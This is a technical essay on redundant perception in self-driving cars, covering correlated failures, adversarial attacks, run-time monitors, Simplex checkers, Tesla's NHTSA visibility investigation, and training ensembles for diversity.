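Failure correlation depends on the inputs as well as on the channels. A correlation of zero measured in ordinary driving applies to the obstacles that cars happen to meet. Suppose only one obstacle in a billion would defeat both channels. A car will hardly ever meet it by chance, but an attacker who works out what it looks like can put it in front of any car.

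Let *a* be the share of encounters in which someone is attacking the car. Then

P(both fail) = (1 − *a*) × P(both fail without an attack) + *a* × P(both fail under attack)

Ordinary test driving gives an estimate only of the probability without an attack. Suppose that two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, independently, so that both miss one in a million. If someone attacks one encounter in 100,000 and succeeds 90% of the time, the attacks add nine joint failures per million encounters, and the total is ten times higher. (These figures are hypothetical.)

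An attack affects this calculation as fog does, by raising the channels' miss rates together. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, multiplying the three sensors' miss rates under attack gives 89%, close to the 90% of frames in which all three missed the vehicle. The sensors may have been failing almost independently during the attack, but this gave no protection because each sensor nearly always failed.

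Fog is easier to include in a safety argument than attacks are, because weather records show how common it is. The frequency of attacks depends on attackers' motives and abilities, and it may rise sharply once someone publishes a cheap method. The Fréchet bounds don't solve this problem, because they depend on the channels' separate miss rates, which an attack also changes.

An attacker who knows both channels can mislead them together even if they share no weakness. Suppose that **w**_A and **w**_B, the vectors for the two detectors, are at right angles, so the most damaging change for A has no effect on B. A change that combines both directions equally lowers each score by 1/√2, or about 71%, of what a change of the same size could achieve against one detector alone. The attacker can make up the difference by making the change about 1.4 times as large. Real networks aren't linear, and a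 physical object can't produce every possible change in an image or a point cloud, but a transfer rate of zero doesn't rule out a joint attack.

### Practical limits and consistency checks

These attacks are hard to carry out. Cao, Wang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, assumed that the attacker knew the target software completely. That is realistic for open-source systems, but to attack a manufacturer's private software, the attacker would have to reverse-engineer a car or rely on an attack developed on other software also working on the target. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and found that most tested their attacks only on recorded data or in simulation. Studies of attacks on lidar and radar usually assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

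An attack also has to keep working as the car approaches and the view changes. Cao, Wang and colleagues designed their attack for many positions at once, which kept the success rate above 95% at simulated distances of 5 to 35 metres, compared with about 80% without this step. Zhu and colleagues prepared their attack for a particular road and target vehicle. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has simpler options, such as dropping something heavy on the road. But when every car in a fleet runs the same software, an attacker who succeeds against one car can probably repeat the attack on the others.

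Separate channels do make the attacker's task harder, depending on the voting rule.

| The car brakes when | Channels to mislead to hide an obstacle | Channels to mislead to cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an obstacle | 2 | 1 |
| Both channels report it | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three channels report it | 2 | 2 |

False stops are a realistic goal for an attacker. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li et al., 2021) describes attacks that hid vehicles from camera-lidar detectors and made the detectors report distant objects that did not exist.

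A car can compare its sensors' reports to detect ordinary detection errors and attacks that mislead only one sensor, and then slow down. Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks for camera-radar systems. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to mislead both sensors so that their reports are consistent with each other.

Sensors often disagree even when nobody is attacking. On nuScenes, 31% of the labelled objects were found by only one of the two networks. A car that slowed for every disagreement would hardly move, so the designer has to tolerate some, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance. The false lidar points in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion* were harder to catch because they lay in the same direction as real objects. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so its image could still seem to agree with the lidar.

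Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies proposed defences using several sensors, often without testing them against the attack in question. The defences that researchers have tested were only partly effective. Cao, Wang and colleagues tried filtering the sensor data and retraining a camera network on attacked examples, but their attack still succeeded at least 66% of the time. Retraining by Zhu and colleagues reduced the success of their own attack from 94% to 50%. (Developers can also train several networks together so that attacks transfer less easily between them.)

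A simpler check might have detected the altered traffic cone. The cone still reflected laser pulses, even though the lidar network didn't report it. A rule that flags any group of lidar points well above the road surface, without trying to recognise the object, would be much harder to defeat with a small change of shape. But it would also flag spray and exhaust fumes, so the designer would have to accept more false alarms or find another way to filter them out.

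## Can a monitor check a network whose features it shares?

The rule for detecting the altered cone would use the lidar points directly, without the lidar network. Developers more often build a monitor on top of the network it checks. A monitor is a component that judges at run time whether to trust another component's output. The network's backbone has already turned the image into features, the numbers its later layers use to identify objects, so the monitor only has to check whether those features look normal. This takes little extra computing, but an error in the features can mislead the detector and the monitor at the same time.

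What matters for safety is how often the detector misses an obstacle and the monitor gives no warning:

P(miss and no warning) = P(miss) × P(no warning, given a miss)

Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, and its monitor flags 95% of the strange inputs in a benchmark. The rate of unnoticed misses is 10⁻³ multiplied by the share of the detector's own misses that the monitor fails to flag, which the benchmark doesn't measure. If the monitor flags only 40% of those misses, the rate is 10⁻³ × 0.6 = 6 × 10⁻⁴. This is 12 times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ obtained by using the 5% of benchmark inputs left unflagged, and it means the monitor reduces unnoticed misses by a factor of 1.7 instead of 20.

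### Distance and energy

Most of these monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. The developer runs the training examples through the network and records the average feature vector *μ*_c for each class *c*, such as cars or pedestrians, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. For a new input with features *z*, the monitor calculates

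*d*(*z*) = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c)

The monitor computes the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. It warns if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a monitor in 2020 that uses the network's outputs instead. A classifier gives each class a score *s*, and the energy score combines them all:

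*E* = −log(exp *s*₁ + exp *s*₂ + … + exp *s*_K)

An input that scores 10 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist has an energy of about −10. An input that scores 3, 2 and 1 has an energy of about −3.4. The monitor would flag the second input because its higher energy means no class fits well.

Object detection adds a difficulty that image classification doesn't have. Many monitors score each object the detector reports, so they have nothing to score for an obstacle it misses. To catch misses, the monitor has to examine the whole image, or every region of it, which creates more opportunities for false alarms.

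### Feature collapse

Training rewards a backbone for separating the training classes from one another and from the background, but not for preserving details that don't help with this. The backbone may therefore give a strange object almost the same features as a familiar one, an effect researchers call feature collapse.

Let φ be the backbone, *h* the detector's later layers and *g* the monitor. Suppose the backbone maps the pale roof of an overturned lorry onto the features of an empty road under a bright sky:

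φ(lorry) = φ(empty road)

If the shared backbone φ maps a lorry and an empty road to the same features, then *h*(φ(lorry)) = *h*(φ(empty road)), so the detector reports no obstacle. The monitor also classes the lorry as familiar, because *g*(φ(lorry)) = *g*(φ(empty road)). A better formula for *g* can't help, because the backbone has discarded the difference between the two inputs. Lowering the threshold until the monitor flags the lorry would also make it flag the empty road.

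A shared backbone does less harm when the error arises in the layers after it. If the lorry's features lie far from all the training features but the later layers don't use them, a distance monitor can still give a warning. Collapse is often partial, too. Lee and colleagues improved their monitor by combining distances from several layers, since earlier layers retain more of the image's detail.

Other researchers have tried to prevent collapse by constraining the backbone during training, so that the difference between two inputs' features is at least some fraction of the difference between the inputs. This rules out exact collapse. But the difference between images is usually measured pixel by pixel, and a distant pedestrian changes very few pixels, so the constraint may still allow an image with the pedestrian to have nearly the same features as one without.

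### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

A detector can handle many strange objects correctly and still miss an ordinary pedestrian. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects the network's wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs resemble the training data. They call inputs that the network gets wrong "out of model scope". In experiments on popular datasets, they found that a monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by this measure doesn't identify the one that best detects errors.

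In a hypothetical set of 100,000 encounters, a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 2% of familiar ones, but only about 40% of the network's misses.

| | Encounters | Detector misses | Misses with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | 200 | 40 | 38 |
| Familiar objects | 99,800 | 60 | about 1 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | about 39 |

The detector misses unfamiliar objects more than 300 times as often as familiar ones, but most of its misses involve familiar objects because they are much more common. About 2,000 of the monitor's warnings concern familiar objects, and only about one of these coincides with a miss. The developer therefore has to either respond mildly to warnings or raise the warning threshold and catch fewer misses.

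The table also assumes that the monitor flags unfamiliar objects at the same rate whether or not the detector missed them. Feature collapse makes this assumption optimistic. The monitor fails to flag ten of the 200 unfamiliar objects, and if the detector also missed all ten, the monitor flags only 30 of the detector's 40 misses on unfamiliar objects. The total number of flagged misses then falls from about 39 to about 31, while the benchmark result stays at 95%.

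The reference data can weaken a monitor too. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a training set often contains examples that the trained network gets wrong. A distance monitor uses these examples to define what is normal, so it may accept similar inputs that the network also gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that removing those training examples produced better monitors.

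### Giving the monitor its own backbone

A separate backbone doesn't discard exactly the same details as the detector's, so it may still distinguish the lorry from the empty road. But it needs much more computation than the distance formula. With 512 features and ten classes, the formula takes about 2.6 million multiplications per object, whereas even a small detection network takes several billion per image. A second backbone as large as the first roughly doubles the computation.

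| What the monitor uses | Extra computing | Failures likely to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's features or outputs | Very little | Objects that the shared backbone maps onto familiar features |
| The same image and its own backbone | Up to a second network | Objects hidden in the image, or weaknesses that both networks learned |
| Another sensor and its own backbone | A second network, plus the sensor | Conditions that affect both sensors, or learned weaknesses |

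A monitor with its own backbone is not always better at catching the detector's errors than one that shares the detector's features. A detector's low score for a pedestrian is direct evidence that it nearly missed them, and a monitor that works only from the image doesn't have that score. Separately trained networks also tend to make some of the same errors. A developer can compare the options fairly only by running each monitor on a large collection of the detector's actual misses.

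### Tesla's visibility warnings

A monitor with its own backbone still depends on the camera if it reads the same images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone to steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection" system meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this system in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the results.

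By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it had reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions with late or missing alerts. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the same condition had apparently impaired both the detection and the warning.

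On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, and said it would examine six more incidents. Tesla had started work on an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

The investigation provides evidence that joint failures happen but doesn't show how often. If an alert comes early enough for the driver to brake, there may be no crash to investigate, so the nine crashes overrepresent cases in which the warning failed. A third is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of FSD's failures that the updated system catches. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to an undercount of crashes.

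A shared camera doesn't make joint failure inevitable. Glare can turn part of an image white, which software can look for directly. Thin fog or dust is probably harder to spot, because a pale, empty image may also show a pale, empty road. NHTSA's summaries don't establish whether Tesla's detection and warning software share a backbone.

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA asked for the tests behind this claim in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and asked whether public statements such as Tesla's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" are accurate.

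In the July letter, NHTSA also asks which visibility conditions the system can't recognise, and how many correct warnings, false alarms and missed conditions Tesla recorded for two versions of its "Vision Failsafe". These counts would show how often the failsafe overlooks fog or glare. They wouldn't directly give the probability that the failsafe gives no warning when FSD misses a vehicle, which could be higher than the overall miss rate if FSD tends to miss vehicles in the same fog that the failsafe overlooks. The alerts before each crash and the time between the last alert and the impact, which NHTSA also requests, would come closer to measuring that probability.

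Even a correct warning helps only if the driver notices it. The letter asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also requests material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title alone doesn't prove that Tesla considered dropping radar a mistake.

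Tesla's answers to 24 questions were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The investigation was still open in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

### A checker that engineers can verify

A second program can independently check something simpler than whether the network is right, such as whether anything is in the way. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed this idea for control systems as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers can verify takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

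Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how Perception Simplex, an earlier design from the same group, applies the idea to obstacle detection. The checker groups lidar points by their geometry, without a neural network. Under stated conditions, it provably detects any obstacle whose height *y* and distance *x* satisfy

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If the network misses such an obstacle, the checker stops the car.

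The formula also limits the car's speed. With hypothetical settings of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, the checker detects a box half a metre tall from 30 metres away. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from about 62 km/h. Another car, 1.5 metres tall, is detectable from 130 metres, which allows about 140 km/h. The maximum speed therefore depends on the smallest obstacle for which the developer wants the guarantee.

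Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. The new design, Synergistic Simplex, lets the checker use lane positions from the neural network, even though developers normally keep such unverified information out of a safety layer. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but if the obstacle is in the next lane, it just releases the accelerator.

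Bansal and colleagues allow a monitor to share features with the network it checks, under an independence condition. They draw the software as a graph with an arrow wherever an error in one function can affect another. The monitor may use a function's output if no path of arrows leads from that function to the network's obstacle detector, or from the detector to that function. They prove that if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, the obstacle error still can't cause an unsafe action. They also prove that using a function upstream of the obstacle detector can break this guarantee, because one error could then cause both the detector and the monitor to fail.

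This condition is weaker than statistical independence. Two functions can meet it and still share a sensor or a backbone that feeds both. The group's test system, for example, uses TransFuser++, a single driving network that computes lanes and obstacles from shared features. If the backbone misrepresents a scene, both outputs may be wrong. The network then misses an obstacle, and the checker may place it in the next lane and fail to brake.

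The proof doesn't cover this case, but Bansal and colleagues calculate its risk. Suppose both functions have failed. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane error by itself causes an unsafe action, *f*₂ the probability that an unchecked obstacle error causes one, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action | If *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5 |
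|---|---|---|
| No checker | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but whether it is depends on *f*₃. If a lane error always misled the checker, Synergistic Simplex would be no safer in this case than a system without a checker. How often the case arises depends on the correlation between lane and obstacle errors, which they didn't measure.

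To test the benefit, the researchers ran each design ten times in simulation, with the network made to ignore a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in every run with the network alone and in none with either checker. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex. All runs were in clear daylight without other traffic, and the researchers assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

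### A checker that may be perfect

The guarantee for Perception Simplex assumes that the checker never fails within its verified domain. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed what a developer can claim if the checker is only "possibly perfect". They call a checker perfect if it never fails on any input it meets in use.

Let *p*_A be the probability that the network misses a randomly chosen obstacle, and *p*_B the probability that the checker is imperfect. If the checker is perfect, the two can't fail together. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the network does. Then

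P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails and checker is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B

The multiplication is valid here because the checker's design either contains a flaw or doesn't, and this stays the same from one obstacle to the next. It therefore has no effect on whether the network will miss the next obstacle. The result needs no assumption about how the two channels' failures are related.

If *p*_A is one in 1,000 and *p*_B is 1%, the bound is 10⁻⁵. A checker known to miss 1% of obstacles would not justify this figure, because it might miss every obstacle that the network misses. A 1% chance that the checker is imperfect is a stronger claim, which the developer has to support with a proof or an exhaustive analysis. That is realistic only for a very simple program.

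The 10⁻⁵ is also an average over the developer's uncertainty about whether the checker is flawed. If the checker is perfect, no car in the fleet has a joint failure, but if it is flawed, every car shares the flaw and the joint probability could be as high as 10⁻³ in each.

Doubts about the two channels may be linked as well. Suppose the 1% chance of an imperfect checker comes from a possible mistake in the requirements, and that this mistake would also raise the network's miss rate to 2%. The network's average miss rate can still be one in 1,000, but the bound becomes 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 20 times higher. Littlewood and Rushby propose setting aside a probability *C* for such shared doubts and assuming that both channels fail if they are justified:

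P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

Here *p*_A and *p*_B describe the remaining cases. If *C* is 10⁻⁴, it adds ten times as much to the total as the product does.

Perception poses a further problem, because a proof about a program doesn't cover the conditions its sensor operates in. If dense fog absorbs the laser pulses, a lidar checker will miss obstacles however carefully engineers have verified its code. The checker is certainly imperfect over the full range of driving conditions, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the network's own miss rate.

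A developer can instead apply the result only within the checker's verified domain and count every network miss outside that domain as a joint failure. Suppose 1% of encounters fall outside the domain, because of fog or very low obstacles, but account for 30% of the network's misses. Those misses contribute 3 × 10⁻⁴ to the joint failure probability. The other 70% contribute at most 7 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 7 × 10⁻⁶. Reducing *p*_B from 1% to zero would therefore lower the joint failure probability by only about 2%.

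## Can diversity be trained into redundant networks?

A checker that engineers can verify protects the car only within its verified domain. Outside that domain, the backup for a neural network is usually a second network, and separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes. Developers can try to make the networks differ by varying the random seed, architecture, training data, input or training objective. They can also add a term that penalises similarity between the networks to the loss, the number that training tries to minimise.

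### Less correlated but no safer

Two networks can reach a lower failure correlation, the obvious aim of training for diversity, just by getting worse. Suppose both fail on the same 1% of images, so their failure correlation ρ is 1. If each then starts to fail on another 4%, with no overlap between the two sets, ρ falls to 0.16. The networks still fail together on the original 1%, and each now fails five times as often.

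The relevant measure is therefore how often both networks fail. If each fails with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), which gives these results for some hypothetical pairs.

| Pair of networks | Each fails | ρ | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.5 | 0.51% |
| Less correlated and less accurate | 3% | 0.2 | 0.67% |
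| Less correlated, equally accurate | 1% | 0.2 | 0.21% |
| More accurate, equally correlated | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.20% |

When ρ is much larger than *p*, the probability that both networks fail is roughly ρ*p*. Giving up accuracy to reduce the correlation therefore makes joint failure less likely only if ρ falls by a larger factor than *p* rises. Cutting each network's failure rate from 1% to 0.4% helps about as much as cutting ρ from 0.5 to 0.2, provided that ρ doesn't rise as the networks improve. But among the language models that Goel and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones made more similar errors.

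### Seeds, architectures, data and inputs

The easiest way to make two networks differ is to change the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared this with larger changes. They paired ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with others that differed from it in various ways. For each pair, they counted the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that only one of the two classified correctly.

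| How the second network differed | Images only one network got right |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 8.5% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 8.5–11.3% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% |
| Training dataset, often with a new objective | 12.5–23.0% |

All these networks were 74% to 78% accurate, so lower accuracy can't explain the trend. At a fixed accuracy, the joint failure rate falls by one point for every two-point increase in the right-hand column.

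The 23% figure came from ALIGN, which Google trained to match web images with their captions. ALIGN and ResNet-50 were each about 76% accurate, but averaging their outputs gave 83.4%. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds reached only 77.3% together. CLIP, another network trained on captions, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects and worse on plants and animals, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The networks with the least similar errors mostly differed in both dataset and objective, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

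Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also counted the images that neither network got right. There were 7,154 with a new seed, 6,246 with a different architecture and 5,192 with a different dataset. (These counts are lower than the accuracies in the same paper imply, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the numbers themselves.)

Gottschalk and colleagues found that splitting one dataset in two did not reduce joint failures in their experiments on handwritten letters, so it is a poor substitute for collecting a second dataset. A developer who wants the larger benefit of a second dataset would need recordings from different roads.

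Giving each network a different input can help more than changing the network. Gottschalk and colleagues tested five networks on identical images of letters and another five on views of a digit from different angles. All five letter networks were wrong together in about 4% of cases, compared with about 3% for the digit networks, even though each letter network was much more accurate on its own. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the different views seem to have more than made up for the digit networks' lower accuracy.

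### Rewarding different outputs

Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed negative correlation learning in 1999 for networks whose outputs are averaged, such as several estimates of a distance. As Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues explain in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), the method is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to minimising

average of (*f*ⱼ − *y*)² − β × average of (*f*ⱼ − *f̄*)²

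Here *f*ⱼ is the estimate from network *j*, *y* is the true value and *f̄* is the average estimate. The first term penalises each network's error. The second rewards estimates that differ from the average, and β sets the size of the reward. The networks train independently when β = 0. At β = 1, the two terms together equal the squared error of the average estimate, so the networks train as one system.

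That seems ideal, since the average is what the system will use. But suppose an obstacle is 50 metres away and two networks both estimate 52. Now shift one estimate up by *t* metres and the other down by *t*. The average stays at 52, the first term becomes 4 + *t*², and the spread becomes *t*². The loss is then

4 + (1 − β)*t*²

At β = 1, the loss is 4 whether the networks estimate 52 and 52 or 42 and 62. The networks look diverse in the second case, but they have learned nothing different about the obstacle. Above β = 1, the loss falls without limit as the estimates move apart.

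Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion and found it in practice. In their tests on distance-like numerical estimates, subtracting each network's constant offset typically removed about half the apparent diversity at β = 1. Dropping some of the networks also degraded performance much more than it did when the networks were trained independently. This is a serious flaw for redundancy, because each channel has to work when the other fails.

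On ImageNet, training the networks together (β = 1) lowered the accuracy of their combined output for all eight architectures tested, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained together.

A smaller reward does less harm but doesn't necessarily help. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested a classification version of this loss and three other ways to reward different predictions. With three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% at β = 0 to 71.1% at β = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9. Across all the methods and datasets, encouraging diversity made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. It improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks.

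Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the networks are already right. If three large networks each assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct label "pedestrian", they can differ more only if at least one becomes less confident in that label. Small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, so increasing their diversity can help more. A technique that changed only the wrong predictions would avoid the problem, but that would require knowing which predictions on new images will be wrong.

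They also found that combining different architectures helped slightly at a given accuracy, but choosing more accurate networks helped much more, even though their predictions were more alike. The result with ALIGN is consistent with this, because ALIGN had learned from a different dataset and Abe and colleagues treat additional training data as an exception.

Their results concern the averaged output, whereas a car with a one-out-of-two vote brakes if either network reports an obstacle. Such a car could benefit from a pair whose average is worse, as long as fewer obstacles are missed by both networks and the extra false alarms are tolerable.

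### Penalising shared errors

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to change only the errors. Suppose network A reads a handwritten "g" as a "q". Their loss adds the penalty

−log(1 − probability that B gives to "q")

The penalty is 2.3 if B gives "q" a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if B gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss applies the same rule to A whenever B is wrong. It averages these penalties over the training images, multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the networks' ordinary losses.

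The penalty discourages B from repeating A's wrong answer, but B can also avoid it by outputting a different wrong answer, such as "y". If the only possible answers were obstacle and no obstacle, B would have to be right to avoid A's mistake.

For two networks reading handwritten letters, a moderate penalty (λ = 7.5) lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.5. Joint accuracy rose from 93.5% by almost one point. The researchers define this term in two ways, but 93.5% fits the share of letters that at least one network reads correctly, so joint failures probably fell from 6.5% to about 5.6%. At λ = 200, the correlation was below 0.3, but average accuracy had dropped from 91% to 72%. Two networks that were each 72% accurate would both fail on 7.8% of letters even if their errors were independent.

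With five networks, the effect depended on the voting rule.

| Training | Mean ρ | All five wrong | At least three wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.67 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Together, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| Together, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 7% | 36% | 70% |

A moderate penalty helps slightly if one correct network is enough, but it makes a majority vote worse. It also increases how often at least one network is wrong, which could mean more false alarms in a car. At λ = 100, the five networks' accuracies ranged from 39% to 91%, so training had reduced the correlation largely by making some of them less accurate. Gottschalk and colleagues could bring the mean correlation to zero, but the networks then did worse. A loss that penalised the correlation directly made it negative, although it improved the combined results less than the first loss had.

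The penalty also had the least effect on errors made with high certainty, which are the hardest to notice. It cut the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07 on the eighth of letters where the two networks were least certain, but the correlation stayed at 1 on the eighth where they were most certain.

The penalty did not help networks that saw digits from different angles. The share of digits that all five got wrong was 3% without it, 4% at λ = 10 and 12% at λ = 100. In 2021 Gottschalk and colleagues left open whether the penalty would help networks that detect objects with different sensors. Large networks may pose a further difficulty because they often classify nearly all their training images correctly, leaving few errors for the penalty to act on.

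### Shared features and unfamiliar images

Two networks can make different errors on a test set and still depend on the same feature. Suppose two networks both recognise stopped vehicles at night by their tail lamps, and every vehicle in the test set has its lamps on. Each network misses 1% of these vehicles for unrelated reasons, so both miss 0.01%. If one stopped vehicle in 2,000 on real roads has no lights, both networks miss it, and the joint miss rate is about 0.06%. It is six times the measured rate, and more testing on the same kind of images would not reveal the difference. (The figures are hypothetical.)

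*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. The networks could have used either colour or shape, but training favours the simplest feature that works, and they used colour. When the researchers coloured the test digits at random, accuracy was 12.3%, close to guessing. Training a second network from a new seed doesn't solve this problem if it learns the same feature.

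Their method, D-BAT, makes two networks agree on labelled images and disagree on unlabelled ones. It trains network A normally, then trains B with an extra term. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that A and B give to "obstacle" in an unlabelled image. The term is

−α log[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that A and B would give different answers if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. It is 0.18 if both are 90% sure of an obstacle, and 0.82 if A is 90% sure of an obstacle and B is 90% sure there is none. The term therefore penalises agreement, and α sets the weight of this penalty relative to fitting the labelled images. D-BAT changes predictions directly, and this changes the features the networks learn. For example, if A relies on colour, B can fit the labelled images and avoid the penalty by learning shape.

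The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network and of the better network in a D-BAT pair. In the last column, the unlabelled images came from a different source than the test images.

| Test | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random colours | 12–27% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Cars and trucks, each joined to a misleading digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
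| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Household and office items in a new style | 50–52% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

Pagliardini and colleagues report accuracy, but their digit results also limit how often two networks can fail together. Two networks that are each 12.3% accurate must both fail on at least 75% of digits. If one network in a pair is 90.2% accurate, both fail on at most 10%.

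The benefit depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. For the cars and trucks, most of it disappeared when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, B can learn to recognise which set an image belongs to and contradict A only on the unlabelled set, without learning a new feature.

If B were forced to disagree with A while the car was driving, a one-out-of-two vote would catch every obstacle on which B contradicts A, because with two possible answers one network is right whenever they disagree. But B would also contradict A on empty roads, and the car would brake unnecessarily. Forced disagreement is therefore safer as a way to make B learn different features from A than as a rule for how B should behave on the road.

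### Reducing adversarial transfer

Some methods are designed to protect against attacks rather than ordinary errors. Pagliardini and colleagues mention earlier work that pushes networks' gradients (the vectors **w**_A and **w**_B in the account of adversarial transfer) towards right angles to each other. *DVERGE* (2020) aims to keep networks from relying on the same fragile features.

Suppose *s* is an image of a pedestrian and *x* is an image of an empty road. The method changes *s* slightly until one of B's layers produces nearly the same features as it does for *x*. A person looking at the altered image, *s̃*, still sees a pedestrian. Network A then trains with the loss

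−log *p*_A(empty road | *x*) − α log *p*_A(pedestrian | *s̃*)

The first term rewards A for classifying the ordinary image correctly. The second, weighted by α, rewards A for recognising the pedestrian that the alteration hides from B. B trains in the same way on images altered to mislead A. With more than two networks, the second term covers each of the others, and it averages over different layers and images. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives this loss and notes that in practice DVERGE drops the first term.

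If the training succeeds, an attack designed for B is less likely to work on A. But the loss does not directly address ordinary errors, so a low transfer rate is not evidence of a low joint failure rate in ordinary driving.

### How far joint failures fell

The table compares pairs or groups with the same number of networks. The driving result compares two pairs of detectors from Nagao and Machida's simulator. One pair was FCOS and SSD, the other was two versions of YOLO, and the two pairs had similar average accuracy.

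| Technique | Test | Change in joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture instead of a new seed | ImageNet | −13% |
| Different dataset instead of a new seed | ImageNet | −27% |
| Very different detectors instead of two similar ones | Driving simulator | About −50% |
| Separate halves of one dataset | Handwritten letters | None |
| Moderate error penalty, two networks | Handwritten letters | About −14% |
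| Moderate error penalty, five networks | Handwritten letters | About −25% |
| Strong error penalty, five networks | Handwritten letters | About +75% |
| D-BAT | Digits with random colours | At least −87% |

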